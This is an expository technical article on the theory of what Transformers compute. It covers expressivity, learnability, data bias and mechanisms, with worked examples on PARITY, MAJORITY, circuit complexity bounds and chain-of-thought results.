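# What a Transformer computes: what it can express, what training finds, what the data favour, and how attention and MLP layers carry it out

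## The four questions and the terms they need

A Transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and computes a vector for each position, which it can use to make a prediction. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and large language models now use it to predict the next piece of text from the text so far. Engineers choose the architecture and the training objective, but training sets the function that the finished model computes by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights. Researchers then have to work out what that function is.

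Several fields study the problem, with rather different tools. Dutta (2025) lists their questions in the abstract of *Transformers as token-to-token function learners*, a talk given at the DESY research centre in Hamburg on 26 September 2025. Dutta takes understanding a Transformer to mean understanding the functions it implements, and asks which functions the architecture can approximate in theory, which of those gradient descent can learn, which functions a given training distribution implicitly favours, and how the parts of the network carry them out. (Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the error on training examples.) The list ends with "and so on", so Dutta did not offer the four questions as complete. The abstract also gives no definitions, and the questions are hard to keep apart without them.

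### The forward pass

The forward pass is the computation from input to output with the weights held fixed. The formulas here follow the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) but use simpler notation.

Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token $w_i$ has an embedding $E(w_i)$, a vector of $d$ numbers. Attention without a mask ignores word order, so the model adds a positional encoding $p(i)$ that depends only on the position:

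$$x_i = E(w_i) + p(i)$$

Vaswani and colleagues used sines and cosines of different frequencies as the entries of $p(i)$. Theorists often prefer a simpler choice, such as $i/n$ for an input of length $n$.

From here on, each position carries a running vector $x_i$, called the residual stream. A layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result to it.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head has three matrices that turn each vector into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets how much of $v_j$ reaches position $i$:

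$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{\ell}\exp(q_i \cdot k_\ell/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{head}_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The exponential-and-divide step is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. In a language model, a causal mask limits the sums to positions $j \le i$, so no position has access to later text. A layer runs several heads in parallel and adds up their outputs. Softmax attention gives every unmasked position some weight, so theorists call it soft attention. Many proofs replace it with unique hard attention, an idealisation in which a head selects exactly one position with the top score.

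The MLP layer (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Layer normalisation keeps the size of the vectors under control. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their spread:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\text{var}(x) + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

The learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ rescale and shift each entry, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Strobl and colleagues observe that layer normalisation is Lipschitz-continuous (its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its input) exactly when $\varepsilon > 0$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the division can magnify a tiny difference between two vectors without limit, and some proofs about Transformers depend on this magnification.

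In the common "pre-norm" arrangement one full layer is

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(x))$$

while the 2017 design normalised after each addition instead. After the last layer, a matrix $U$ with one row per vocabulary item turns the final vector into a probability for each possible next token:

$$P(w_{i+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_i) = \text{softmax}(U\,\text{LN}(x_i) + b)$$

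To generate text, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs again. The tokens it writes before its answer, which it can read back, form a chain of thought. For yes-or-no functions, theorists replace the vocabulary with a single number at the last position and read the answer from its sign.

### Two test functions and their sensitivity

Much of the theory concerns functions on strings of zeros and ones, especially PARITY and MAJORITY. PARITY outputs 1 when the number of ones is even, and 0 otherwise. MAJORITY outputs 1 when ones outnumber zeros. Both depend on every bit of the input, but in very different ways, and the standard measure of this difference is sensitivity. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) use sensitivity to explain why Transformers learn some functions far more easily than others.

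The sensitivity $s(x,f)$ of a function $f$ at a string $x$ is the number of bits whose flipping changes the output. Average sensitivity is the mean over all $2^n$ strings of length $n$:

$$\text{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} s(x,f)$$

With three bits there are only eight strings to check.

| Number of ones | Strings | PARITY | Sensitivity of PARITY | MAJORITY | Sensitivity of MAJORITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
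| 0 | 000 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 011, 101, 110 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 111 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Flipping any bit changes the parity, so PARITY has sensitivity 3 on every three-bit string, and its average is also 3. MAJORITY has sensitivity 2 on 001, because flipping either of the first two bits gives a second 1 and changes the answer, while flipping the last bit gives 000, whose majority is still 0. All six strings that contain both 0s and 1s have sensitivity 2, and 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5.

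The gap widens as inputs get longer. PARITY's average sensitivity is always $n$, while MAJORITY's grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, because flipping one bit can change the majority only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal. For 101-bit inputs, the averages are 101 and about 8.

Average sensitivity doesn't show how sensitivity varies from string to string. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the sensitivity profile, which records how many strings have each sensitivity value. FIRST, the function that copies the first bit, has an average sensitivity of only 1, below MAJORITY's, but like PARITY it has no string with sensitivity zero.

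MAJORITY has a short solution in attention. If a head's queries are all zero, every score is equal and every position gets weight $1/n$. If the value vector is 1 for a one and 0 for a zero, the head's output at the last position is the fraction of ones in the string. The sign of that fraction minus one half gives the answer. No similar method works for PARITY, because flipping one bit changes the fraction by only $1/n$ but must reverse the answer.

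### Defining the four questions

Following Kövér and colleagues, write $T(\theta, x)$ for the output of a Transformer with weights $\theta$ on input $x$. Expressivity concerns the set of all functions that some choice of weights computes:

$$\mathcal{F} = \{\, T(\theta, \cdot) : \theta \in \Theta \,\}$$

The meaning of a result about this set depends on the input lengths it covers and the margin it requires. Most theorists require a single $\theta$ to work for inputs of every length because, as Strobl and colleagues note, a fixed maximum length collapses many classes of problem into one (a big enough network can store all the answers). The margin matters in the MAJORITY construction above, where the final number on a nearly tied string of odd length is only $\pm 1/(2n)$, which shrinks towards zero as strings get longer. The construction succeeds if only the sign has to be correct. Kövér and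 colleagues require the output to clear a fixed threshold at every length, and by that standard the construction fails unless a later step, such as layer normalisation, enlarges the margin.

Learnability needs more ingredients: a training procedure $A$ (which includes the initial weights, the optimiser and the number of steps), a distribution $D$ over inputs, and a sample size $m$. Draw $m$ inputs from $D$, label them with $f$, train, and call the result $\hat f$. The learnable functions are those for which this nearly always ends close to the target:

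$$\mathcal{L}(A, D, m) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \Pr[\text{err}_D(\hat f, f) \le \eta] \ge 1-\delta \,\}$$

where $\eta$ is the tolerated error and $\delta$ the tolerated chance of failure. The form comes from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, Leslie Valiant's definition, which Bhattamishra (2026), in *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models*, sets out for this setting. Valiant's version is stricter about data, since it requires success under every distribution with a polynomial amount of data and computing time. It is also more generous, because any algorithm may do the learning. The generosity matters for parities. Efficient algorithms for learning them from clean examples exist, so a Transformer's trouble with PARITY under gradient descent is a fact about the network and its training, and no sign that the problem is hard for everyone.

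Implicit data bias concerns a distribution over functions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) writes this distribution as $P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S)$, the probability that a network trained by stochastic gradient descent on the dataset $S$ ends up computing $f$. A distribution is needed because a training set rarely determines a single function. Suppose $S$ contains the six three-bit strings that mix zeros and ones. The table shows that PARITY and MAJORITY agree on all six and differ only on 000 and 111. Two more functions fit the same data. One outputs 1 exactly when there are two ones, and the other outputs 0 exactly when there is a single one. Both have an average sensitivity of 2.25. A learner that prefers low sensitivity will choose MAJORITY, even though all four functions fit the six examples equally well. Adding 000 to the training set with the label 1 would rule MAJORITY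 out.

In the example, the preference for low sensitivity is an inductive bias, which comes from the architecture, the initial weights or the optimiser, while the arrival of 000 is a change in the data. $P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S)$ depends on both. Mingard compared it, across a range of architectures and datasets, with the probability that randomly drawn weights compute $f$ given that they fit $S$, and found that this second probability accounts for most of the pattern in the first. Much of the preference therefore comes from how weights map to functions, before any optimiser is applied. To isolate the contribution of the data, an experimenter has to hold the training procedure fixed and compare the results of training on two different datasets.

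Implementation concerns the intermediate vectors that a single trained $\theta$ computes between input and output. Different intermediate vectors can produce the same function. A MAJORITY head could average values of 1 and 0 and compare the result with one half, or average values of 1 and −1 and compare the result with zero, and the outputs would be the same. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formally defines what it means for a network to implement a particular algorithm. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the network is treated as a low-level causal model and the proposed algorithm as a high-level one, and the two have to be consistent. Researchers test this by intervening on both. For the MAJORITY head, a researcher would run the network on one string, replace the head's output with its value from a second string, and check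 whether the answer becomes the one the algorithm gives for the second string's fraction of ones. In large language models, researchers accept an approximate match.

The learnable functions lie inside $\mathcal{F}$, as Dutta's word "subclass" suggests, but which functions are learnable depends on the data and the training procedure. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) gives an example in ordinary fully connected networks. When each input bit is far more likely to take one value than the other, gradient descent on a parity reaches zero training loss efficiently, but the learned function still makes a non-negligible share of errors on uniformly random strings. Nearly all the biased strings contain about the same number of ones, so the network gets the answer right for strings like those and has little to constrain it on others. This is the six-string problem on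 a larger scale. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) shows a more general dependence on the data. For a broad family of parity-like targets, gradients carry very little information about which target is correct without a carefully tuned input distribution. The starting weights matter as well. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent on regular neural networks efficiently learns the parity of all input bits when every initial weight is randomly plus or minus a fixed value, and that adding enough Gaussian noise to those weights prevents it.

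Learnability and data bias both describe the distribution over trained functions. A function $f$ is learnable from $D$ exactly when, for typical samples labelled by $f$, this distribution concentrates within $\eta$ of $f$. When it does not, the probability lies on other functions, and a study of data bias would try to identify them.

### Learning theory and Marr's levels

Learning theory has a decomposition of its own, older and more exact. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, state it as an inequality. Let $R(f)$ be the average loss of $f$ over the data distribution, $\hat R(f)$ its average loss on the training sample, and $R^*$ the lowest loss any predictor could reach. Then

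$$\mathbb{E}[R(\hat f)] - R^* \;\le\; \Big(\inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}} R(f) - R^*\Big) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big|R(f) - \hat R(f)\big| + \mathbb{E}\Big[\hat R(\hat f) - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \hat R(f)\Big]$$

The first term is the approximation error, which arises because the model can represent only a limited set of functions. It corresponds to expressivity. The second is the statistical error, which many textbooks call generalisation error, and it arises because a finite sample can be misleading. The last is the optimisation error, the training loss that the algorithm failed to remove. Dutta's split combines the last two under learnability, which obscures Bhattamishra's distinction between statistical hardness (too few examples to identify a good answer) and computational hardness (enough examples, but no feasible search). Dutta's split also lacks a common unit. Jiao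 and colleagues can add bounds on the three errors to obtain a guarantee about the trained network, but there is no comparable way to add Dutta's four answers.

The inequality does not address the other two questions. If the data distribution covers only the six mixed strings, PARITY and MAJORITY both have zero loss, and no term in the inequality distinguishes them. The inequality also doesn't describe how the weights produce the output. Its statistical term takes the worst case over all of $\mathcal{F}$, which grows with the network. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that some architectures used in practice have so many parameters that the classical trade-off between approximation and complexity suggests learning should be impossible. Such networks learn anyway, which is a good reason to study which functions training favours, as well as how many functions the network can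 express.

The other comparison comes from the study of vision. The neuroscientist David Marr argued that an information-processing system needs explanation at several levels. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) listed four "nearly independent" levels, which his 1982 book *Vision* reduced to three. Marr's example was a cash register, which the University of Edinburgh's course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* describe at each level. The computational level is the theory of addition, with rules such as commutativity. The algorithmic level is the procedure of adding the least significant digits first and carrying. The implementation level is the wires and transistors.

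Jumelet's *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) sorts research methods for language models the same way, with behavioural tests at the top, probes of internal representations in the middle, and methods that trace individual network components at the bottom. Dutta's question about implementation covers both of the lower levels. His other three questions have no counterpart in Marr, who took the system as given and did not address how it came to compute one function rather than another. Marr's colleague Tomaso Poggio also saw this gap, and proposed an updated scheme in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012). Neuralize Lab's *Poggio's proposal for revised "Levels of Understanding" framework* reports that the new scheme adds learning and evolution.

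Marr's top level also covers why a given function is the right one for the job, which the four questions leave out. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) imagines that physiologists find a cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. They would know that the cell exists, but not why it is there or how to build one from simpler cells. For language models, reasoning about why a function is the right one can start from the training objective, since people wrote it down. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes how next-token training leads to the prediction that models should do better when the correct answer is a common string, even on tasks where frequency ought to be irrelevant. Asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it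 was 29.

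## Proofs of what a Transformer can express

A proof about expressivity starts from a mathematical description of the architecture and works out which functions are in $\mathcal{F}$, the set that the architecture can compute with some choice of weights. A construction proves that a particular function is in $\mathcal{F}$ by giving weights that compute it. An upper bound shows that every function in $\mathcal{F}$ belongs to some known class. Strobl and colleagues found that published results can seem to contradict one another when theorists make different assumptions about attention, numerical precision or positional encodings.

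### Universal approximation at a fixed length

The broadest construction covers almost every function, but only for inputs of one length. Chulhee Yun and colleagues published it in 2020. Fix a length $n$ and let each token be a vector of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, so that an input $X$ is a $d \times n$ table. Take any continuous function $f$ from such tables to real tables of the same shape, any tolerance $\epsilon > 0$ and any $1 \le p < \infty$. Then some Transformer $g$ with positional encodings satisfies

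$$\left(\int \|f(X) - g(X)\|_p^p \, dX\right)^{1/p} \le \epsilon$$

Each layer needs only two one-dimensional heads and an MLP with four hidden units, because the construction relies on the number of layers for its expressive power. Without positional encodings, the theorem holds only for permutation-equivariant functions, for which reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way.

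The proof uses attention and MLP layers for different steps. MLP layers first round every number in the input to a grid with spacing $\delta$, which leaves finitely many possible inputs. Attention layers then compute a "contextual mapping", which gives each token a number that depends on both the token and the whole sequence. For example, the word "bank" would get different numbers in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. An MLP could not do this step because it works on one position at a time. More MLP layers then map each number to the right output.

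The lookup needs a very large number of layers. A grid with spacing $\delta$ has $(1/\delta)^{dn}$ cells, and the number of layers grows roughly in proportion to that count. With one number per token, ten tokens and a spacing of 0.1, there are ten billion cells. The network is in effect a table of answers, so the theorem doesn't show that a Transformer of realistic size can compute $f$. The theorem also bounds only the error averaged over the whole domain, so errors can be large on a small region.

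Later proofs need far fewer attention layers. *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?* proves that a single self-attention layer with two feed-forward networks can approximate any continuous permutation-equivariant function on a compact domain. The one attention layer can capture the context of the entire sequence, but the feed-forward networks still have to match an output to every region of the input space. The proof also doesn't guarantee that a network built for 100 tokens will work on 101.

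### Circuits as a yardstick

Most other results concern a single network that must handle inputs of every length. Theorists usually ask whether it can decide if a string belongs to a formal language, which is a set of strings, such as all bit strings with an even number of ones. A network recognises the language if it accepts every string in the set and no others.

Transformers are usually compared with Boolean circuits of fixed depth, because both do a fixed number of rounds of parallel work. A circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. It has a fixed number of input wires, so recognising a language takes a family of circuits, one for each input length. The class $\mathsf{AC}^0$ contains the languages recognised by circuit families whose depth stays constant and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. These circuits use NOT gates, and AND and OR gates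 that can take any number of inputs. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ has the same limits on depth and size but also allows majority gates, which test whether most of their inputs are 1.

Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser showed in 1984 that PARITY and MAJORITY are outside $\mathsf{AC}^0$. Both are in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. A single majority gate computes MAJORITY. A circuit for PARITY can use threshold gates (majority gates with some constant inputs added) to test, for each even $k$, whether the string has exactly $k$ ones, and combine the results with an OR.

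### What hard attention recognises

Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, proved that transformers with unique hard attention recognise only languages in $\mathsf{AC}^0$. This upper bound holds for any positional encoding that depends on the position and the input length, and for heads with or without a mask.

The argument is that a head can collect little information if it selects a single position. Suppose each layer has $H$ heads. After one layer, the vector at a position is a function of at most $H+1$ input tokens and their positions, and after $L$ layers it is a function of at most $(H+1)^L$, a number that doesn't depend on $n$. Recording these tokens and their positions takes about $\log n$ bits, so each position has only polynomially many possible vectors. A circuit can therefore have the result of every possible score comparison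 built into its wiring, and use AND and OR gates to find the position with the highest score. Each layer needs only constant depth, so the circuit for all $L$ layers does too.

So no network of this kind recognises PARITY, MAJORITY or the language of balanced brackets with unlimited nesting. The bound is not tight, because Transformers with unique hard attention also cannot recognise some languages in $\mathsf{AC}^0$. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) cite a proof of this by Pablo Barceló and colleagues in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

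Under different assumptions, *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves the exact result in its title. The transformers have no positional encodings and use a strict mask, under which each position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself. A language is star-free if it can be built from single symbols using union, concatenation and complement (all strings not in a given set), without the "repeat any number of times" operator. The language $(ab)^*$, which consists of $ab$ repeated any number of times, is star-free because its strings are the ones that don't start with $b$, don't end with $a$, and contain neither $aa$ nor $bb$. The language $(aa)^*$ is not star-free, because recognising it requires telling even lengths from odd ones.

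Yang and colleagues prove the equivalence using linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about positions in a sequence. Its main operator is "since", and the formula $\phi$ since $\psi$ is true at a position if $\psi$ is true at some earlier position and $\phi$ is true at every position between. A single head can compute this. It attends to the most recent earlier position where $\psi$ is true or $\phi$ is false, and the formula holds if $\psi$ is true there. MLP layers handle "and", "or" and "not". Yang and colleagues also show how to translate any such Transformer into a formula, which gives the upper bound.

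Small changes to the assumptions affect which languages the network can recognise. If positions can attend to themselves, as in standard Transformers, the network can no longer distinguish a symbol from the same symbol repeated, so it can't recognise $(ab)^*$. Adding sine and cosine positional encodings with rational frequencies enlarges the class of recognisable languages to all regular languages in $\mathsf{AC}^0$, including $(aa)^*$. Regular languages are those that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. PARITY is regular but not in $\mathsf{AC}^0$, so the network still can't recognise it. The frequencies Vaswani and colleagues chose in 2017 were not rational, so the theorem doesn't quite describe their encoding.

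### What soft attention cannot exceed

Soft attention can average over the whole input, which is enough to compute MAJORITY, a function outside $\mathsf{AC}^0$. Average-hard attention, also called saturated attention, is an idealisation that splits the weight equally among all positions tied for the top score, and it can do the same. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) shows that Transformers with this kind of attention stay within $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if their internal values are floating-point numbers.

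Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove the standard upper bound for soft attention in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. If every number inside the network has $O(\log n)$ bits, where $n$ is the input length, a Transformer recognises only languages in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. The assumption is mild, since 17 bits are enough to give each of 128,000 positions its own number. The circuits that simulate the Transformer need majority gates because attention adds up $n$ numbers, which AND, OR and NOT gates cannot do at constant depth.

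Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that the circuits are uniform, meaning that one small program can generate the circuit for any input length. Without that condition, $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains languages that no computer can decide, because the circuit for each length can have arbitrary answers built in. Uniformity lets theorists compare Transformers with ordinary algorithms.

The bound has consequences for familiar problems, though most of them depend on unproved conjectures. If $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{P}$, the class of problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time, then no log-precision Transformer can solve every system of linear equations in a single forward pass, or decide for every context-free grammar and string whether the grammar generates the string. Strobl and colleagues give a simpler example, which is to decide whether a sequence of shuffles of five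 objects returns them all to their original order. A machine with 120 states, one for each arrangement, can do this, but a fixed-depth Transformer cannot if $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than the class $\mathsf{NC}^1$, as most complexity theorists believe.

These limits hold only for sufficiently long inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a Transformer may easily solve the same problems when $n$ is small, and the theorem doesn't give the length at which it begins to fail. Proving the limits without the conjectures would be hard. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, lower bounds for unmasked Transformers would imply lower bounds for a type of constant-depth circuit that existing proof techniques cannot handle.

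### Counting programs that compile into attention

To show how a Transformer can compute something, theorists often write a program in C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs translate into soft-attention Transformers. A program computes one value at each position, either a truth value or a whole number. The language's characteristic operation counts the positions up to the current one that satisfy a condition. Programs can also add and compare counts, and combine truth values with "and", "or" and "not".

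MAJORITY takes three lines. Here $Q_1(j)$ means that the token at position $j$ is a 1, and $\#[j \le i]$ counts over all positions up to $i$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
C_1(i) &:= \#[j \le i]\; Q_1(j) \\
C_0(i) &:= \#[j \le i]\; Q_0(j) \\
Y(i) &:= C_1(i) > C_0(i)
\end{aligned}
$$

The answer for the whole string is the value of $Y$ at the last position. On the string 01101:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
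|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $C_1$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| $C_0$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $Y$ | false | false | true | false | true |

The compiled Transformer reads the string with a start symbol in front, at position 0. Each counting line becomes an attention head that averages with equal scores, as in the earlier MAJORITY construction. Because the average includes the start symbol, the heads for $C_1$ and $C_0$ output $C_1(i)/(i+1)$ and $C_0(i)/(i+1)$ at position $i$. One more head, whose value is 1 at the start symbol and 0 elsewhere, outputs $u = 1/(i+1)$.

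The comparison line goes to the MLP. The MLP doesn't have the counts themselves, but the fractions share a denominator, so their difference $D = (C_1(i) - C_0(i))/(i+1)$ has the right sign. It is also a whole-number multiple of $u$, so

$$\max(0, D) - \max(0, D - u)$$

equals $u$ when ones are ahead and 0 when they are not. This matters when a later step has to count how often the comparison came out true, because the size of the lead has now disappeared. The remaining problem is that $u$ shrinks as $i$ grows. If the network stores "true" as the pair $(u, 0)$ and "false" as $(0, u)$, layer normalisation with $\varepsilon = 0$ turns the pairs into $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ for any $u$, provided that the other entries of the vector scale with $u$ as well.

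Balanced brackets of one type need a count of a comparison. A string is balanced if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones and no prefix has more closing than opening:

$$
\begin{aligned}
C_{(}(i) &:= \#[j \le i]\; Q_{(}(j) \\
C_{)}(i) &:= \#[j \le i]\; Q_{)}(j) \\
V(i) &:= C_{(}(i) < C_{)}(i) \\
C_V(i) &:= \#[j \le i]\; V(j) \\
Y(i) &:= \big(C_V(i) = 0\big) \wedge \big(C_{(}(i) = C_{)}(i)\big)
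\end{aligned}
$$

The string $())($ has two brackets of each kind but is not balanced:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| $C_{(}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $C_{)}$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $V$ | false | false | true | false |
| $C_V$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $Y$ | false | true | false | false |

At position 2 the program has read $()$ and correctly reports that it is balanced. The violation at position 3 stays in the count $C_V$, so the program rejects the full string even though it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. On $(())$, $V$ is never true and the program accepts.

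The compiled network has two layers. Heads in the first layer compute $C_{(}$ and $C_{)}$, and the first MLP computes $V$. A head in the second layer averages $V$ over the prefix to get $C_V$, and the second MLP computes $Y$. Because this language is outside $\mathsf{AC}^0$, no Transformer with unique hard attention can recognize it, however deep the Transformer is.

*Counting Like Transformers* (2024) proves that C-RASP is exactly as expressive as a temporal logic with counting, and compiles that logic into masked softmax Transformers with a start symbol. Compiling C-RASP directly, as above, would take more layers but fewer vector dimensions. Either construction shows that soft attention can do at least what C-RASP can.

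### PARITY and the influence of one token

Whether a Transformer can handle PARITY can depend on how success is defined. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that soft attention cannot handle it under certain conditions, but in 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a soft-attention Transformer that computes it.

Hahn's argument concerns how much one token can affect the output of a long computation. Suppose that the scores in a head always lie between $-A$ and $A$, which is the case when the weights are fixed and the vectors stay bounded. Then no position can receive much of the attention:

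$$\alpha_{ij} \le \frac{e^{A}}{n\,e^{-A}} = \frac{e^{2A}}{n}$$

Now flip the bit at one position and compare the two runs. Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the largest change in the vector at any other position after $\ell$ layers. At the start $\Delta_0 = 0$. A head at one of these other positions receives the large change at the flipped position with weight at most $e^{2A}/n$, and receives changes of at most $\Delta_\ell$ from everywhere else. If the MLP and layer normalisation magnify differences by at most a fixed factor, then for some constant $K$

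$$\Delta_{\ell+1} \le K\left(\Delta_\ell + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

After a fixed number of layers, the change is therefore at most $C/n$, where $C$ depends on the weights and the depth but not on the input length. For PARITY, the flip must reverse the answer, so the network's output probabilities before and after the flip must fall on opposite sides of one half. Since they differ by at most a constant multiple of $1/n$, both approach one half as $n$ grows. The same argument applies to MAJORITY only on nearly tied strings.

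None of this prevents the output from landing on the correct side of one half every time. Chiang and Cholak made use of that gap. Their positional encoding includes $i/n$ and $(-1)^i$, which is 1 at even positions and $-1$ at odd ones. In simplified form, put a start symbol at position 0, let $N = n+1$ be the total number of positions and let $k$ be the number of ones. A head with equal scores computes $k/N$ at every position. The MLP at position $i$ then computes

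$$h_i = \max\!\Big(0, \tfrac{k-i+1}{N}\Big) - 2\max\!\Big(0, \tfrac{k-i}{N}\Big) + \max\!\Big(0, \tfrac{k-i-1}{N}\Big)$$

This equals $1/N$ when $i = k$ and 0 everywhere else, so the network marks the position whose number equals the count of ones. For the string 0110, which has two ones, it marks position 2.

The next layer determines whether the marked position $k$ is even. One head uses $(-1)^i$ to give even positions a score of 1 and odd positions a score of $-1$, and another head does the reverse. Each head averages the values $h_i$, giving more weight to positions with higher scores. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a positive number if $k$ is even and a negative number if $k$ is odd. The sign is correct at every length, but the difference is only about $1.5/N^2$ in size, or roughly 0.0000015 for a thousand tokens.

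Strobl and colleagues explain why the two results are consistent. Hahn assumed that every position-wise function is Lipschitz-continuous and that success requires confident predictions. The version of the Chiang and Cholak construction described above satisfies the continuity assumption, but its predictions are not confident. Another version uses layer normalisation with $\varepsilon = 0$ to enlarge the tiny output, which makes the predictions arbitrarily confident but violates the continuity assumption. Every implementation that Strobl and colleagues knew of sets $\varepsilon > 0$, so Hahn's assumption is closer to practice.

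### Chain of thought, depth and padding

The $\mathsf{TC}^0$ bound applies to a single forward pass. With chain of thought, a model runs a new pass for each intermediate token, in sequence, which makes PARITY easy. For the input 1011, the model can write "odd, odd, even, odd", and each step needs only the previous word and the next bit.

How much power a model gains depends on how many tokens it can write. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the known results for $O(\log n)$-bit precision:

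| Intermediate tokens | Attention | Languages recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Soft | Only languages in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | Average-hard | Only languages decidable in time proportional to $n^2$ |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Average-hard | Exactly $\mathsf{P}$ |
| Unlimited | Soft | Everything a Turing machine can recognise |

A Transformer given only a few extra tokens therefore stays within $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Hongjian Jiang and colleagues published the result for soft attention with unlimited tokens in 2026. Earlier proofs had relied on average-hard attention and arbitrary precision.

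The constructions behind these results simulate a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, which moves a head along a tape, reading and rewriting symbols. No vector in the Transformer is big enough to store the tape, so each new token in the chain of thought records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the Transformer adds up all past moves to get the head's current location, attends to the most recent step at which the head was there, and retrieves the symbol written at that step.

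These theorems require a long chain, which sometimes cannot be shortened. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite 2025 work by Alireza Bavandpour and colleagues, who proved minimum chain lengths for several algorithmic problems under hard attention.

Extra layers are another way to get more sequential steps. Yang and colleagues proved that each additional layer lets the masked hard-attention networks above recognise more languages. One example is the language of strings over $a$, $b$ and $c$ that contain $k$ copies of $a$ in a row after every $c$ is deleted. A network with $k$ layers can recognise this language, but $k-1$ layers are not enough. Networks of any fixed depth still stay within the same circuit class, and going beyond it requires the depth to grow with the length of the input.

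A Transformer can solve the shuffling problem if its depth grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Each layer combines neighbouring pairs of shuffles into single shuffles, which halves the list, so a list of 1,024 shuffles takes ten layers. Attention fetches the neighbour, and the MLP looks up the combination in a table of $120 \times 120$ entries. The same method works for any regular language, since each symbol acts on the states of a finite machine much as a shuffle acts on objects. In 2025 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that more standard Transformers with depth proportional to $\log n$ can recognise any regular language and decide whether two points in a graph are connected.

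Padding adds blank tokens to the input, which give the network more positions to compute on in parallel but no more sequential steps. If the depth is fixed and the number of blanks is polynomial, the padded input is polynomially long, so the $\mathsf{TC}^0$ bound still applies. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that average-hard-attention Transformers with polynomial padding recognise exactly the languages in uniform $\mathsf{TC}^0$. If the network can also repeat its layers a number of times that grows with $\log n$, it can recognise languages that no one knows how to recognise with $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuits.

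### From possible weights to trained weights

Changing a single assumption reverses several of these results, and precision is the clearest case. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that soft attention with a constant number of bits recognises only languages in $\mathsf{AC}^0$, which excludes MAJORITY, although the construction that recognises MAJORITY with one averaging head is about as simple as a Transformer can be. With so few bits, a weight of $1/n$ rounds to zero once $n$ is large enough. Strobl and colleagues add that the outcome may depend on whether the network rounds after every addition or only at the end of a sum, which they leave to future research.

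What a Transformer can express also depends on its size. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that log-precision Transformers capture all of $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if the dimension of their vectors grows polynomially with the input length. But then a longer input requires a different network.

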